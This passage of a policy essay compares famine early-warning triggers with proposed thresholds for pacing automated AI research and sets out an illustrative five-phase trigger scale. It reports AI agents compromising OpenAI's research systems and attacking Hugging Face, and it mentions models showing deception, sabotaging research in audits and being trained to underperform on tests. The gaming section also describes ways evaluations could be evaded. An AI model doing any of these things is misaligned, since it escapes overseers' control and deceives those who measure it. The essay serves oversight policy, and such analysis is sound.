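IFP found that the letter rested on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace development is a good response. It thought the first claim had empirical support, although the speed-up that would follow was uncertain. The other two depended more on qualitative arguments. IFP nevertheless considered the risks serious enough to justify preparation, and tried to turn the vague word "pacing" into an if-then rule:

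1. Specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them.
2. If a company exceeds a threshold, encourage it to move computing power and staff away from those activities.
3. Direct those resources towards wider use of existing AI, or towards research that makes further automation safer. The research could improve the models themselves or strengthen society's defences against them.

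Under this rule, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent weekly or daily jumps in dangerous abilities. It compares such jumps to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which marked a large advance in hacking ability.

OpenAI's experience last summer suggests that a company can redirect computing power quickly, though not necessarily to safer work. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Most of the computing power it gave its Astra models during this period went to testing safety and security improvements.

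On 7 August, OpenAI again restricted work on Astra because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, OpenAI cut Astra's computing by 59.2 per cent but gave other models 17.2 per cent more, which offset about 85 per cent of the reduction. These figures imply that total computing for this kind of training fell by only about 2 per cent. A rule that restricts one activity without specifying where the freed resources should go might therefore just move the research to another model.

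To help governments see what is happening, IFP also recommends that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and that CAISI place staff inside AI companies. Companies would publish how much computing they spend on experiments designed by AI, how often people review the work, and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. But IFP opposes making these disclosures compulsory, and would limit legal duties mainly to risk management, incidents and whistleblowing. OpenAI, by contrast, says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Compulsory reporting would be a better basis for a trigger, because a company about to reach a threshold would have the strongest reason to stop volunteering its data.

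### The case against slowing down

Slowing AI research could delay medical treatments, scientific discoveries and economic growth. IFP gives this as the main reason to be cautious about deciding to slow down. The harm is hard to estimate but could be very large, and much of it would fall on people who would have benefited from a delayed treatment.

This objection is stronger against a general pause than against IFP's version. Many benefits depend on more people using existing models, and IFP would put more resources into that. But some would come only from more capable models, and moving researchers to other work would delay those.

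Another objection is that a slowdown would mostly restrain careful developers. If only American companies had to comply, Chinese competitors could catch up. Axios describes the companies' own position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by continuing while the others slowed down. In response, IFP proposes developing ways to verify that rivals are keeping an agreement, such as monitoring computing hardware, and tightening export controls to extend the American lead. These aims may conflict, because China has less reason to cooperate with a scheme designed to keep it behind.

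Automated research could also make AI safer. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher could work on alignment and on defences against dangerous AI, so a broad restriction could slow the work that would make it safe to continue. IFP's proposal exempts safety research, but much research improves both safety and capability, and companies would have an incentive to label it as safety work.

Finally, the danger may never arise. IFP acknowledges that full automation might only keep progress at its current rate, or that gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the debate about a self-reinforcing acceleration rests on weaker data than most people realise, and call for experiments to settle it. This uncertainty is a good argument against slowing down now, but a much weaker one against preparing to do so. Better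 measurement would be useful whoever is right, and IFP thinks an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

### Thresholds nobody has set

The July letter contains no thresholds, and IFP leaves them for CAISI to develop with companies and outside experts. Several basic questions are still open:

- *Which activities count.* Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, but nobody has agreed on which tasks would be dangerous to automate fully.
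- *How much acceleration is too much.* Anthropic uses a factor of two for its own framework. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so a government that adopted the same number would also have to fix the method and the baseline in advance.
- *How much human oversight is enough.* IFP wants CAISI to specify this for automated research, but does not propose a level.
- *How much to move, and for how long.* IFP does not say what share of a company's computing should shift, or what would allow the company to shift it back.

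IFP also asks how long policymakers would have to make a decision if progress stayed exponential, and the answer depends on how lead time is calculated. Under its proposal, crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of moving resources, and neither the government nor companies are asked to commit to particular guidelines. IFP argues that the main value lies in planning the response together beforehand. However, aid agencies in Somalia had both plans and warnings in 2011 and still waited for someone to decide.

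## What the famine and AI cases share and where they differ

Famine warnings and AI thresholds have gone wrong in similar ways. The table compares them on four problems.

| Problem | Famine finding | Nearest AI finding | Strength of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicators | Somalia, 2022: tens of thousands died while the death rate stayed below the famine threshold | SB 53: most reporting duties begin only after death, injury or other harm | Strong |
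| Disputed evidence | Gaza, 2025: the same nine surveys gave malnutrition thresholds of about 15 and 23 per cent | Anthropic, 2026: METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method | Moderate |
| Reluctance to declare | Sudan, 2024: the government left the IPC the day before a famine finding | Anthropic, 2026: the public report put the speed-up below the threshold of two, while the private one was less certain | Moderate: similar motives, but few AI cases |
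| Late response | Somalia, 2011: donors waited through eleven months of warnings | OpenAI, 2026: the company noticed irregular activity in May, and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Weak |

The table includes these AI examples because they resemble famine cases, and most come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have published a lot about themselves. The four matches are therefore weaker evidence than four matches in a random sample of AI cases would be.

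### How close the parallels are

In both fields, the most persuasive evidence tends to arrive last. Anthropic (2026) reports that quick biology tests are no longer enough to determine whether its models are dangerous. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. In 2011, donors in Somalia likewise had rainfall figures before they had death rates.

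Missing data make disputes harder to settle. *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies* (Maxwell and Hailey, 2020) drew on interviews with 339 people about six countries, most of them at risk of famine. It found that the evidence rules protect against false declarations of famine but do little to prevent missed ones. A government that wants no talk of famine can stop anyone from collecting data on deaths. The research institute IFPRI (2023) called for a revised protocol that would work in war zones. The IPC's weaker evidence grade helps, since it let the Famine Review Committee infer deaths in Gaza, but Um Baru still went unclassified.

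AI companies can also withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's assessment. But evaluators with access to a model can repeat a disputed test, whereas famine analysts can't go back and survey Gaza City as it was in August 2025.

The reluctance to declare famine is visible in the data. In one analysis of Yemen, Maxwell and Hailey found that in 158 of 330 districts, the share of people rose with each phase up to Phase 4, then dropped to zero in Phase 5. That would be plausible only if aid were reaching exactly the families who needed it most. People they interviewed attributed the pattern to analysts' fear of using Phase 5.

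Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, has described similar pressure there. Under the old version, a finding that a model had passed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account supports his case for removing that requirement, but it is still notable because he worked on the assessments.

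The parallel is weakest for late response, because no AI warning has yet preceded a catastrophe. AI companies have sometimes acted faster than famine donors. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether they were necessary, and OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure when it found that agents had compromised its research systems. Publicity may matter as much for AI as it does for famine. Bailey cites research suggesting that one *New York Times* article brings more American emergency aid than 1,500 deaths. But it is too early to say whether governments will also wait for a disaster before acting on AI.

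The main lesson from the famine cases is that governments and companies should decide before a warning arrives who will do what, because otherwise they tend to delay. There are several reasons to doubt that this applies to AI.

### No past catastrophes to learn from

A famine has a defined end state, and analysts have watched many crises approach it. In 2022 they could point out that two failed rainy seasons had been enough to cause famine in Somalia in 2011. Nobody knows what score on a virology test, or what pace of automated research, would precede an AI disaster. People don't even agree on what the end state of a rapid AI transition would be.

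Because AI has no comparable history, its triggers can't copy the famine scale's numbers or its method of setting them. The lesson about delay still mostly applies. Officials delayed because acting on a false alarm would hurt them more than waiting, and that can be true of a new danger as well as a familiar one. The lack of history may even make delay worse. Bailey thinks donors responded faster in the Sahel in 2012 because they were ashamed of what had happened in Somalia, and AI developers have no comparable failure to remember.

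A long record can also create false confidence. L.H. Lumey, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, told Nutrition Insight that the IPC's mortality thresholds were meant for rural Africa, not for middle-income cities. In Gaza, the threshold was about 25 times the normal death rate. If famine thresholds can fit a new setting this badly after decades of experience, AI thresholds should be treated as provisional from the start.

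### Disagreement about the remedy

Aid agencies know broadly what starving people need: food or cash, clean water and health care. The IPC Famine Review Committee wrote in August 2025 that the famine in Gaza could be "halted and reversed". AI companies have a similar known response for biological weapons, with several using filters to block dangerous requests.

People disagree about the basic response to automated AI research. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies should pause because nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate. Karnofsky thinks a pause by one company would probably do more harm than good. The Institute for Progress would move computing power and staff to other work. Some remedies do not exist yet. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found a security standard designed to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently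 not possible".

Acting quickly is less valuable in itself for AI than for famine. In a famine, almost any early food aid is better than none, but a hasty restriction on AI could move research to less careful developers. A government cannot safely attach a drastic measure to a threshold when informed people disagree about whether the measure would help.

But the disagreement is also a reason to start sooner. Bailey describes famine risk as "well understood and badly managed", so knowing the remedy does not guarantee a prompt response. Agencies in Somalia spent months arguing over whether to hand out food or cash. Governments have much more to settle about AI, and they would be unwise to wait until a model passes a threshold before they begin.

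### Jumps between measurements

Hunger usually worsens over months, which gives analysts time to notice, but it can also rise suddenly. In Gaza City, the share of children who were acutely malnourished rose from 4.4 per cent in May 2025 to 16.5 per cent in early July, according to WBHM's *‘Worst-case scenario of famine’ unfolding in Gaza, warns U.N.-backed report*. Most IPC working groups meet only two to four times a year, so a rise like that could happen between two meetings. Analysts saw the rise in Gaza City because aid workers were screening children continually.

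AI abilities could rise even more sharply, because a single training run can produce a model much better than the last. Measurement is also slow compared with development. More than nine months after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-funded randomised trial.

This strengthens the case for acting on leading indicators, since confirmation may come after the model is obsolete. But it weakens the case for graduated warnings like the IPC's five phases, because the lower levels give no advance notice if a model can pass several at once. A buffer below the danger level has the same limitation.

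However, developers have one advantage over famine analysts, who cannot delay a drought until their surveys are finished. A developer chooses when to start a training run and when to release the result, so it can carry out checks before each step.

### Developers who measure their own products

AI developers build the models, run most of the tests and earn money from releasing the models, whereas IPC analysts neither cause the hunger they measure nor profit from it. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" under its new policy.

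Governments that contribute to hunger often influence how it is measured, which weakens the contrast with AI. In South Sudan, according to Maxwell and Hailey, ministers had to review any famine analysis before publication, and the agriculture minister suppressed at least one report. The government fired technical staff who had taken part in a famine declaration, though other officials later got them reinstated. Analysts elsewhere feared for their access, funding or safety.

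If this kind of pressure distorts measurements even when outside agencies take part, measurements are less likely to be reliable when a company makes them alone. The objection therefore strengthens the lesson, and it also means that someone other than the developer should be able to check whether a model has reached a threshold.

Anthropic dealt with the pressure partly by removing the consequence, since its staff can report high risk more honestly if doing so doesn't oblige the company to stop. That may help, but the famine record suggests it will not be enough. A Phase 3 classification doesn't oblige anyone to act, yet *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* found that working groups still tended to place areas just below the Phase 3 threshold. Removing the consequence also removes much of the reason for having a threshold. Independent measurement would reduce the pressure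 on the people measuring without removing the consequence, although the company would still control much of their access.

Combining the roles has a benefit. An IPC analyst who finds famine cannot end the siege that caused it, whereas a developer can delay its next model without anyone's permission, although it can also end the delay on its own.

### The cost of a false alarm

Acting on a false famine alarm mainly costs money, and the aid may do some good anyway. Bailey cited estimates for southern Ethiopia in which donors would save money by acting early even if most warnings were wrong. Acting on a false AI alarm could delay medicines and economic growth, or let a less careful rival take the lead. The harm would fall largely on people who had no part in the decision.

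The same break-even arithmetic applies to AI precautions. Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and either a two-week delay costing $200 million or a six-month pause costing $20 billion would prevent it. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent, but the pause only if it is above 20 per cent, so the same evidence can justify one response and not the other. These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

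The objection therefore changes the lesson, because the evidence needed before acting should depend on how burdensome the action is. It does not justify waiting for certainty before doing anything. Many precautions impose a fairly small burden, including extra tests and the safeguards that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4. A mistaken delay is also easier to undo than the theft of model weights, because a company can end the delay after a few weeks but cannot recall the weights.

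Credibility is harder to recover than money. Karnofsky expects that if one company slowed down on ambiguous evidence, most people would see it as "crying wolf". Somalia's two famine projections had a similar problem, since no famine followed either one. A developer or government can limit this damage by saying clearly that it is acting as a precaution and has not found a danger.

The concern about rivals has no close equivalent in famine relief. A donor that sends food early may pay more than its share, but it doesn't give a competitor a strategic advantage. For AI measures that would set a developer back significantly, such as a long pause, the concern is a strong reason to want several developers or countries to respond together. It is a much weaker objection to measures that barely slow a company down.

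### Fixed triggers for an unfamiliar danger

Fixed triggers may suit only dangers that people understand well, as Karnofsky argues in his defence of Anthropic's new policy. He calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword". It makes the wrong decision harder later if the people who wrote it anticipated the future correctly. Otherwise, it can make the right decision harder, waste safety staff's time and turn people against safety rules in general.

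*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows how hard it is to judge old thresholds. It imagines a commitment written in 2020 to stop development if models showed signs of deception or of pretending to share their developers' aims, and says that models have now met or nearly met all its conditions. This could mean that people have grown used to warning signs that would once have alarmed them, much as donors grew used to emergency levels of malnutrition in Somalia, or that a rule from 2020 would have stopped development over behaviour that turned out to be manageable. The example cannot show which is true, because its conditions were chosen with hindsight.

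Karnofsky's argument is convincing against automatic drastic measures. If a rule requires a long pause and its threshold turns out to be based on the wrong measure, the pause could do a lot of harm and achieve little. Malawi's drought insurance depended on an outdated assumption about maize, even though drought is far better understood than automated AI research.

A trigger can lead to modest measures rather than drastic ones, and Bailey favours this approach even for famine. In his plan, agencies follow a first joint analysis with "no-regret" measures, which are useful whether or not the crisis comes. Funding can increase later, for example after a second failed rainy season.

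An AI trigger could similarly release money for independent testing, give evaluators access to a model or require officials to prepare their options. Those steps are useful under a wide range of views about how dangerous AI is, and a false alarm would waste relatively little. The objection therefore defeats the case for a long pause triggered automatically by an uncertain threshold, but it only slightly weakens the case for automatic preparation and inquiry.

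Inquiry can also become a way to avoid a decision, as it did when officials in the famines of the early 1990s demanded more data. Anthropic's experience with its laboratory trial suggests that an inquiry into an AI model could easily outlast the model. Modest triggers therefore need a deadline and a rule for what happens if the evidence is still unclear by then.

They should also be easy to improve. Karnofsky (2024) argued that AI risk management was still at an early stage, and that releasing imperfect measures early and revising them might be the best way to make progress fast enough. But a critic in the online debate about Anthropic's policy pointed out that a company has not really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Banning revision would still be a mistake, because Malawi needed its insurer to correct a bad rule after the drought. It would be safer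 to let developers propose changes but require someone else to approve any that weaken a rule about to take effect.

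## A worked trigger system for AI

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, write that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how far AI has taken over their research, but that neither has said at what level those figures would trigger limits. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody knows what pacing AI would mean in practice, and that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone works out the details first.

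The trigger system below illustrates how the details could fit together. No government or company uses it, and officials would have to replace its numbers with better ones.

### Cheap steps first

Bailey's phased plan for famine starts small, because uncertainty is greatest when the first warning arrives. It begins with joint planning and "no regret" steps, such as helping households become more resilient, then moves to measures that protect livelihoods. If the rains fail, funding increases and programmes expand, and if they fail again, everyone switches to a full emergency response. Donors promise the later money in advance, on condition that events reach the agreed trigger points.

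Bailey also wants agencies to check their activities against a crisis calendar, which shows when each one would still help. Farmers need seed before the rains and herders need fodder while pasture is scarce, but agencies in the Horn of Africa have delivered fodder when pastures were already recovering.

AI safeguards also need to be timed to stages of development. Better security helps most if it is in place before a company trains a model worth stealing. A limit on using a model for research has to start before the model is used for that work. A check at release would come too late, because companies often use new models internally for research before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes.

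IFP sets similar conditions for early measures on automated AI research. The measures should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger proves unlikely. They should not slow the spread of existing AI or put careful companies at a disadvantage.

### When acting is worth the cost

Forecasters have a simple rule for acting on an uncertain warning. *Playing the long game* (MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd, 2021) traces it to a 1977 paper by Murphy. Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. Acting costs *C* and prevents a share *e* of the loss.

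- Without action, the expected loss is *pL*.
- With action, the expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*, because part of the loss may still occur.

Acting is cheaper when *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* is less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

*p* > *C*/(*eL*)

If *C* is 1, *L* is 20 and *e* is 0.5, it makes sense to act when the probability is above 10 per cent. At 15 per cent, for example, the expected cost is 3 for waiting and 2.5 for acting.

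The simplest version of the rule leaves out *e*, which means assuming that action prevents the whole loss. That would be a bad assumption for AI, because nobody knows how well most precautions work. If the action in this example prevented only a tenth of the loss, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent.

A false alarm can also do harm beyond the cost of the action, and *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* says designers must count that harm. If the extra harm is *K*, perhaps from lost credibility, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*)/(*eL* + *K*). With *K* equal to 1, it rises from 10 to about 18 per cent.

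The next table applies the basic rule to four responses of increasing severity, with *L* fixed at 20. The costs and effects are guesses.

| Response | Cost (*C*) | Share of loss prevented (*e*) | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning and access for evaluators | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Short wait before a new model does AI research | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Long wait and limits on computing | 1 | 0.5 | 10% |
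| Pause in training | 6 | 0.75 | 40% |

The rule depends on several assumptions. It puts the harm from acting and the harm from not acting on one scale, although a delayed medicine and a catastrophe harm different people. It also treats the choice as acting now or never, when waiting a month might bring better evidence. And it minimises average harm over many decisions, which doesn't help if the first mistake is irreversible. People who care more about avoiding the worst outcome should act at a lower probability.

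*Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions* recommends checking that a threshold holds under every plausible combination of costs and losses. For the long wait, letting *L* range from 10 to 40 and *e* from 0.25 to 0.75 gives thresholds from about 3 to 40 per cent. When the estimates are this uncertain, the formula cannot determine whether to impose such a measure. It is more useful for showing that low-cost measures need much less evidence.

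A good trigger can also look bad for years. MacLeod and colleagues simulated decisions based on one seasonal forecast a year, and found that more than a decade could pass before a sound system had clearly saved money. If each AI alarm had an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, there would be a 59 per cent chance that the first five were all false. Before the first alarm, officials should explain that even a good trigger may produce several false alarms in a row.

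### How early to start

If an indicator doubles every *d* months and a response takes *t* months, the indicator will double *t*/*d* times before the response takes effect. To finish in time, the response has to start when the indicator reaches:

danger level ÷ 2^(*t*/*d*)

If the danger level is 100, the indicator doubles every three months and a response takes nine months, the indicator will grow eightfold during the response. The trigger should therefore be 12.5.

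The response time has to include every step. A nine-month response time might consist of up to two months until the next test, one month to classify the result, two for a regulator to decide and four for the company to comply.

The trigger level is sensitive to the doubling time. IFP uses a doubling time of seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which would put the trigger at 41 instead of 12.5. If officials chose 41 but the true doubling time was three months, they would have less than four months to complete a nine-month response.

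The formula also assumes steady growth. If the doubling time fell from three months to two just after the trigger, the indicator would reach 100 in six months. If a new model scored four times as high as the last one, the indicator would jump from 12.5 to 50, leaving only three months. An eightfold jump would leave no time. Designers can allow for this by dividing the trigger by the largest jump they want to guard against. For a fourfold jump, that would lower the trigger from 12.5 to about 3.

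Lower triggers also bring more false alarms, so Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, look for actions that suit both the time available and the risk of acting in vain. For AI, this means the earliest triggers should lead to the cheapest responses.

A trigger also has to suit the institution that will act on it. A threshold that works for the World Food Programme's logistics may be useless to a local nutrition programme deciding whether to stock therapeutic food. *Rethinking Early Warning*, a Food for Humanity Initiative project based at Columbia University, therefore begins by asking each organisation about its decisions, constraints and tolerance for risk.

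The lead-time formula shows how much this matters. With the same danger level of 100 and a doubling time of three months:

| Who acts | Assumed response time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A company that can change its own plans | 1 month | 79 |
| A regulator that already has the legal power | 9 months | 12.5 |
| A legislature that must first pass a law | 18 months | 1.6 |

A legislature that waits for the regulator's trigger will be too late, so it has to grant the powers beforehand. A company that followed a trigger set for the legislature would act more than a year before it needed to.

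### An illustrative five-phase scale

The scale grades each company separately, using two main indicators. The first is the share of research tasks that agents finish without help. The company reports this from a fixed sample of real tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The second is the time horizon of the company's best model, meaning the length of task it completes half the time. Independent evaluators measure this.

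| Phase | Who does the research | Tasks finished unaided | Time horizon | Who classifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Assisted | People set and check each step | Under 10% | Under 3 hours | Measurement panel |
| 2 Delegated | Agents complete tasks that people set | 10% | 3 hours | Measurement panel |
| 3 Accelerated | Agents do much of the daily work | 30% | 12.5 hours | Measurement panel |
| 4 AI-led | Agents run most projects and people check samples | 60% | 50 hours | Review committee |
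| 5 Self-directed | AI develops its successor with little human understanding | 90% | 100 hours | Review committee |

The time horizons come from the lead-time formula, with 100 hours as the danger level and a doubling time of three months. The 100-hour level is arbitrary, since nobody knows what level is dangerous. Phase 2 allows fifteen months to recruit evaluators and write rules, Phase 3 nine months to prepare restrictions, and Phase 4 three months to impose them. OpenAI's October success rate would fall just inside Phase 3, though its researchers chose the test tasks themselves.

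A company enters a phase when at least one indicator passes the line and the other evidence is consistent with it. The evidence is *solid* if both indicators have passed the line and evaluators have checked the company's data. Otherwise it is *reasonable*. The actual speed-up in AI progress has the same role as the death rate in a famine. The panel records the speed-up to check the scale, but a company can enter a phase without it.

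Evaluators need other outside evidence in case a company refuses to let them test its newest models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures and suggests that outsiders start with two they can estimate from public sources: how a company divides its computing and how many researchers it employs. A shift of computing towards running models internally or a fall in the number of researchers could mean that AI is doing more of the research. Both signs are ambiguous, so they are best used alongside the time horizon.

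Each phase has a default action:

| Phase | Default action | Who pays | When the action ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test every two months and agree on baselines | Levy on AI companies | It continues |
| 2 | Within 30 days, release $5 million for joint planning, place evaluators inside the company and begin trials of later measures | Fund that the levy has already filled | When the company and regulator have rehearsed the plan |
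| 3 | Within 30 days, start a 60–90 day wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor, and audit whether staff understand AI's work | The company, with auditors paid from the fund | When two audits in a row find that staff understand the work and catch planted sabotage |
| 4 | Within 90 days, lengthen the wait to nine months and reserve 25% of computing for published safety research | The company, from sales of existing models | When the committee finds the safeguards adequate, or after six months unless it renews the action |
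| 5 | Stop frontier training and use all computing to serve customers | The company, with a public reserve for outside safety research | When the committee finds strong evidence that training can resume safely |

Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei suggested the 60–90 day wait in November. Most of the later actions, including the nine-month wait and the 25 per cent minimum for safety research, come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The company would have to publish that research, and because competitors could read the results, it would have much less incentive to disguise ordinary development as safety work. The project recommends trying out a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent first, which would suit Phase 2.

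The Phase 3 audits follow Bodkin and colleagues. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. They must thoroughly understand how it was designed and what the code does, but need not explain model behavior that nobody in the field can explain. If they fail, work on that piece stops until they understand it. Repeated failures suspend the whole team's right to release anything. The sabotage test comes from Chan and colleagues, who propose instructing an AI system to subvert research in a controlled setting and counting how often the company's checks catch it.

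Moving down a phase is harder than in a famine because hunger recedes after a good harvest, but models keep their abilities. A company moves down only if both indicators stay below the threshold in two tests in a row. This could happen if evaluators correct a faulty test, or if the company withdraws the model and hands less work to AI. Otherwise the phase stays the same, but the restrictions end once the company has met the conditions in the table.

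### Rules drawn from the famine cases

*Evidence is graded separately from severity.* In Gaza, the evidence grade soon disappeared from public statements. In this system, officials cannot ignore the grade because it affects which action follows. Reasonable evidence is enough for the actions in Phases 2 and 3. For Phases 4 and 5, it triggers only the action for the phase below and a 30-day hold on new frontier training while evaluators look for better evidence. Before imposing the full action, the committee must also estimate that the probability of disaster is above the cost-loss threshold, which is 10 per cent for Phase 4 and 40 per cent for Phase 5 in the earlier example.

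*The committee can accept weaker proof when a developer withholds data.* Um Baru went unclassified because fighting kept surveyors out. If an AI company refuses access, the committee can treat reasonable evidence as solid for Phase 4, provided it publishes what it asked for and when. It cannot do this for Phase 5, because a pause is too disruptive to impose based on what a refusal might imply.

The AI committee should publish dissents. One member of the Famine Review Committee disagreed about the camps around Baidoa in 2022 and was narrowly right. Each member of the AI committee should publish a probability as well as an argument, so that others can later see whose forecasts were best.

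*The people who classify should be separate from those who respond.* FEWS NET withdrew its North Gaza alert after the US government, which funded FEWS NET, criticized it. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, to be the central hub for evaluating AI, advise senior officials and support safety work at the companies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department. If Commerce also imposed the restrictions, it would be under pressure to avoid findings that forced it to act. The panel and the committee should therefore be able to publish without any department's approval.

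*Action is the default.* In Somalia in 2011, staff could forward a warning and feel they had done their duty. Bailey wants agencies to record and justify every decision, including decisions not to respond. Under the AI trigger system, the default action goes ahead unless a named official publishes reasons within 14 days for stopping it. The official must give their own estimates of *p*, *C*, *L* and *e*, so that critics can see where they disagree.

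*Results may bunch just below a line.* Michelson and colleagues found this pattern statistically for hunger, but there are too few leading AI companies to do the same here. Instead, a second team should repeat every test whose result falls within 10 per cent of a line, along with a random sample of the others. The panel should publish the measured value and its margin of error as well as the phase, because a 12-hour time horizon is not meaningfully safer than a 13-hour one.

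*The monitor needs protected funding.* The US aid freeze closed FEWS NET for about five months in 2025. Companies should pay the levy three years ahead into a trust that does not need annual government approval. The $84 million a year that IFP recommends for CAISI is a reasonable guide to the monitoring budget.

*The rules should be revised on a schedule.* Early warning protocols tend to change after each activation or every few years, according to Chatham House. AI triggers would need a review at least every six months. A change that loosens a threshold should not apply to a company already within 10 per cent of it. Anthropic, for example, narrowed a security standard eight days before the company had to meet it.

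### Three scenarios

#### A real acceleration

In January, evaluators find that a company's best model has a time horizon of 13 hours. Its agents finish 32 per cent of the sample tasks alone. Both figures exceed the Phase 3 thresholds, so the evidence is solid and the waiting period starts in February. Officials begin to prepare the Phase 4 measures.

If the horizon doubles every three months, it passes 50 hours in July and 100 in October. In July the committee classifies the company as Phase 4. The committee's median estimate of the probability of disaster is 15 per cent, though one member puts it at 4 per cent and publishes the reasons. The official in charge does not object. The longer wait and the computing rule take effect by October, just as the model would have reached the danger level.

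The Phase 3 wait contributes little to this result directly. Lifland estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by about two weeks. Phase 3 helps more by giving the regulator, evaluators and company those months to prepare. If they had started in July, they would not have been ready until the following April.

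#### A false alarm

A company in Phase 2 trains a model whose time horizon appears to be 55 hours, up from 10. Staff have hardly used it, so the company's own task data can neither support nor contradict the result. The committee classifies the company as Phase 4 on reasonable evidence. That triggers the Phase 3 wait and a 30-day hold on new frontier training.

Evaluators write new tasks and discover that the model had seen many of the old ones in training. Its real horizon is 11 hours. The committee lifts the hold, and the company returns to Phase 2 after a second test confirms the result. The company has lost a few weeks, but it could have lost months under an automatic Phase 4 response.

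The committee leaves its original finding online beside the correction, so readers can see what changed. If the longer horizon had been real but no disaster had followed, the committee could only have compared its published assumptions with what happened, as the Famine Review Committee did in Somalia.

#### A developer that withholds data

A company refuses to admit evaluators or share its task data, citing trade secrets. Its newest public model is six months old and has a time horizon of 9 hours. If the company has kept up with a three-month doubling time, its best unreleased model would now have a time horizon of about 36 hours. Outside estimates also suggest that it has moved computing power from serving customers to internal use.

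The panel publishes its requests for access and classifies the company as Phase 3 on reasonable evidence. The waiting period applies. If no new information arrived, the same calculation would put the hidden model past 50 hours about six weeks later. The committee could then treat the evidence as solid for Phase 4, though it would still have to judge whether the risk justified the action.

This could be unfair to a company that has merely fallen behind. But the company can correct the error by giving evaluators access, which is easier than proving its innocence without it. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive measures only with selected auditors or officials, so the panel could publish the phase and evidence grade without revealing trade secrets.

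### Where the system fails

#### Gaming

A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether it has hidden ability, and by having AI auditors review how the company trained it. Both checks require deep access. A company could also divide a long project into short tasks, or have a human approve each step without reading it. The audits would catch some of this, but staff could rehearse for them.

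Even honest measurements may miss the danger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the broader risk of an intelligence explosion. For example, AI with a time horizon of 100 hours could be harmless if it remained poor at choosing what to study, and could be less dangerous than AI that had a shorter horizon but chose well. Time horizons also become harder to measure as tasks grow longer, so the system's main outside indicator is least reliable in the phases where it matters most.

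Lifland's group would rather cap the computing that companies use for AI research than block models at capability thresholds. A cap does not depend on recognising a dangerous model, and it applies to every company in the same way. Lifland also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. If the danger is that close, a system that begins with planning and trials will waste scarce time. People who think the danger is remote object that the early phases would create a bureaucracy with a reason to find emergencies. A phased system is a compromise between these views, and it could act too late or too early.

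#### Rival states

The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones, and would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. A nine-month wait would not use up the whole lead, because American research would continue with older models, but a long pause in Phase 5 could. The six-month limit on Phase 4 lets the committee take rivals into account before renewing the action, although it also gives companies a regular chance to lobby against renewal.

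Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. On that view, a national trigger system can give the United States more time to reach an agreement with China but cannot replace one. Amodei also wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on AI safety, but he opposes a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. An international trigger system would need ways to verify how each country uses its computing power, and each side might suspect the other of hiding some of that power.

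#### Weak enforcement

Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* adds a compliance rate to the cost-loss rule, because people do not always act on a warning. One AI company that ignores a restriction could cause the disaster that the others are trying to prevent, so weak enforcement makes action harder to justify even for the companies that comply. If non-compliance cut the share of loss prevented from 0.5 to 0.2, the threshold for the Phase 4 action would rise from 10 to 25 per cent. If each company endangered only itself, lower compliance would reduce the total benefit but would not change when the other companies should act.

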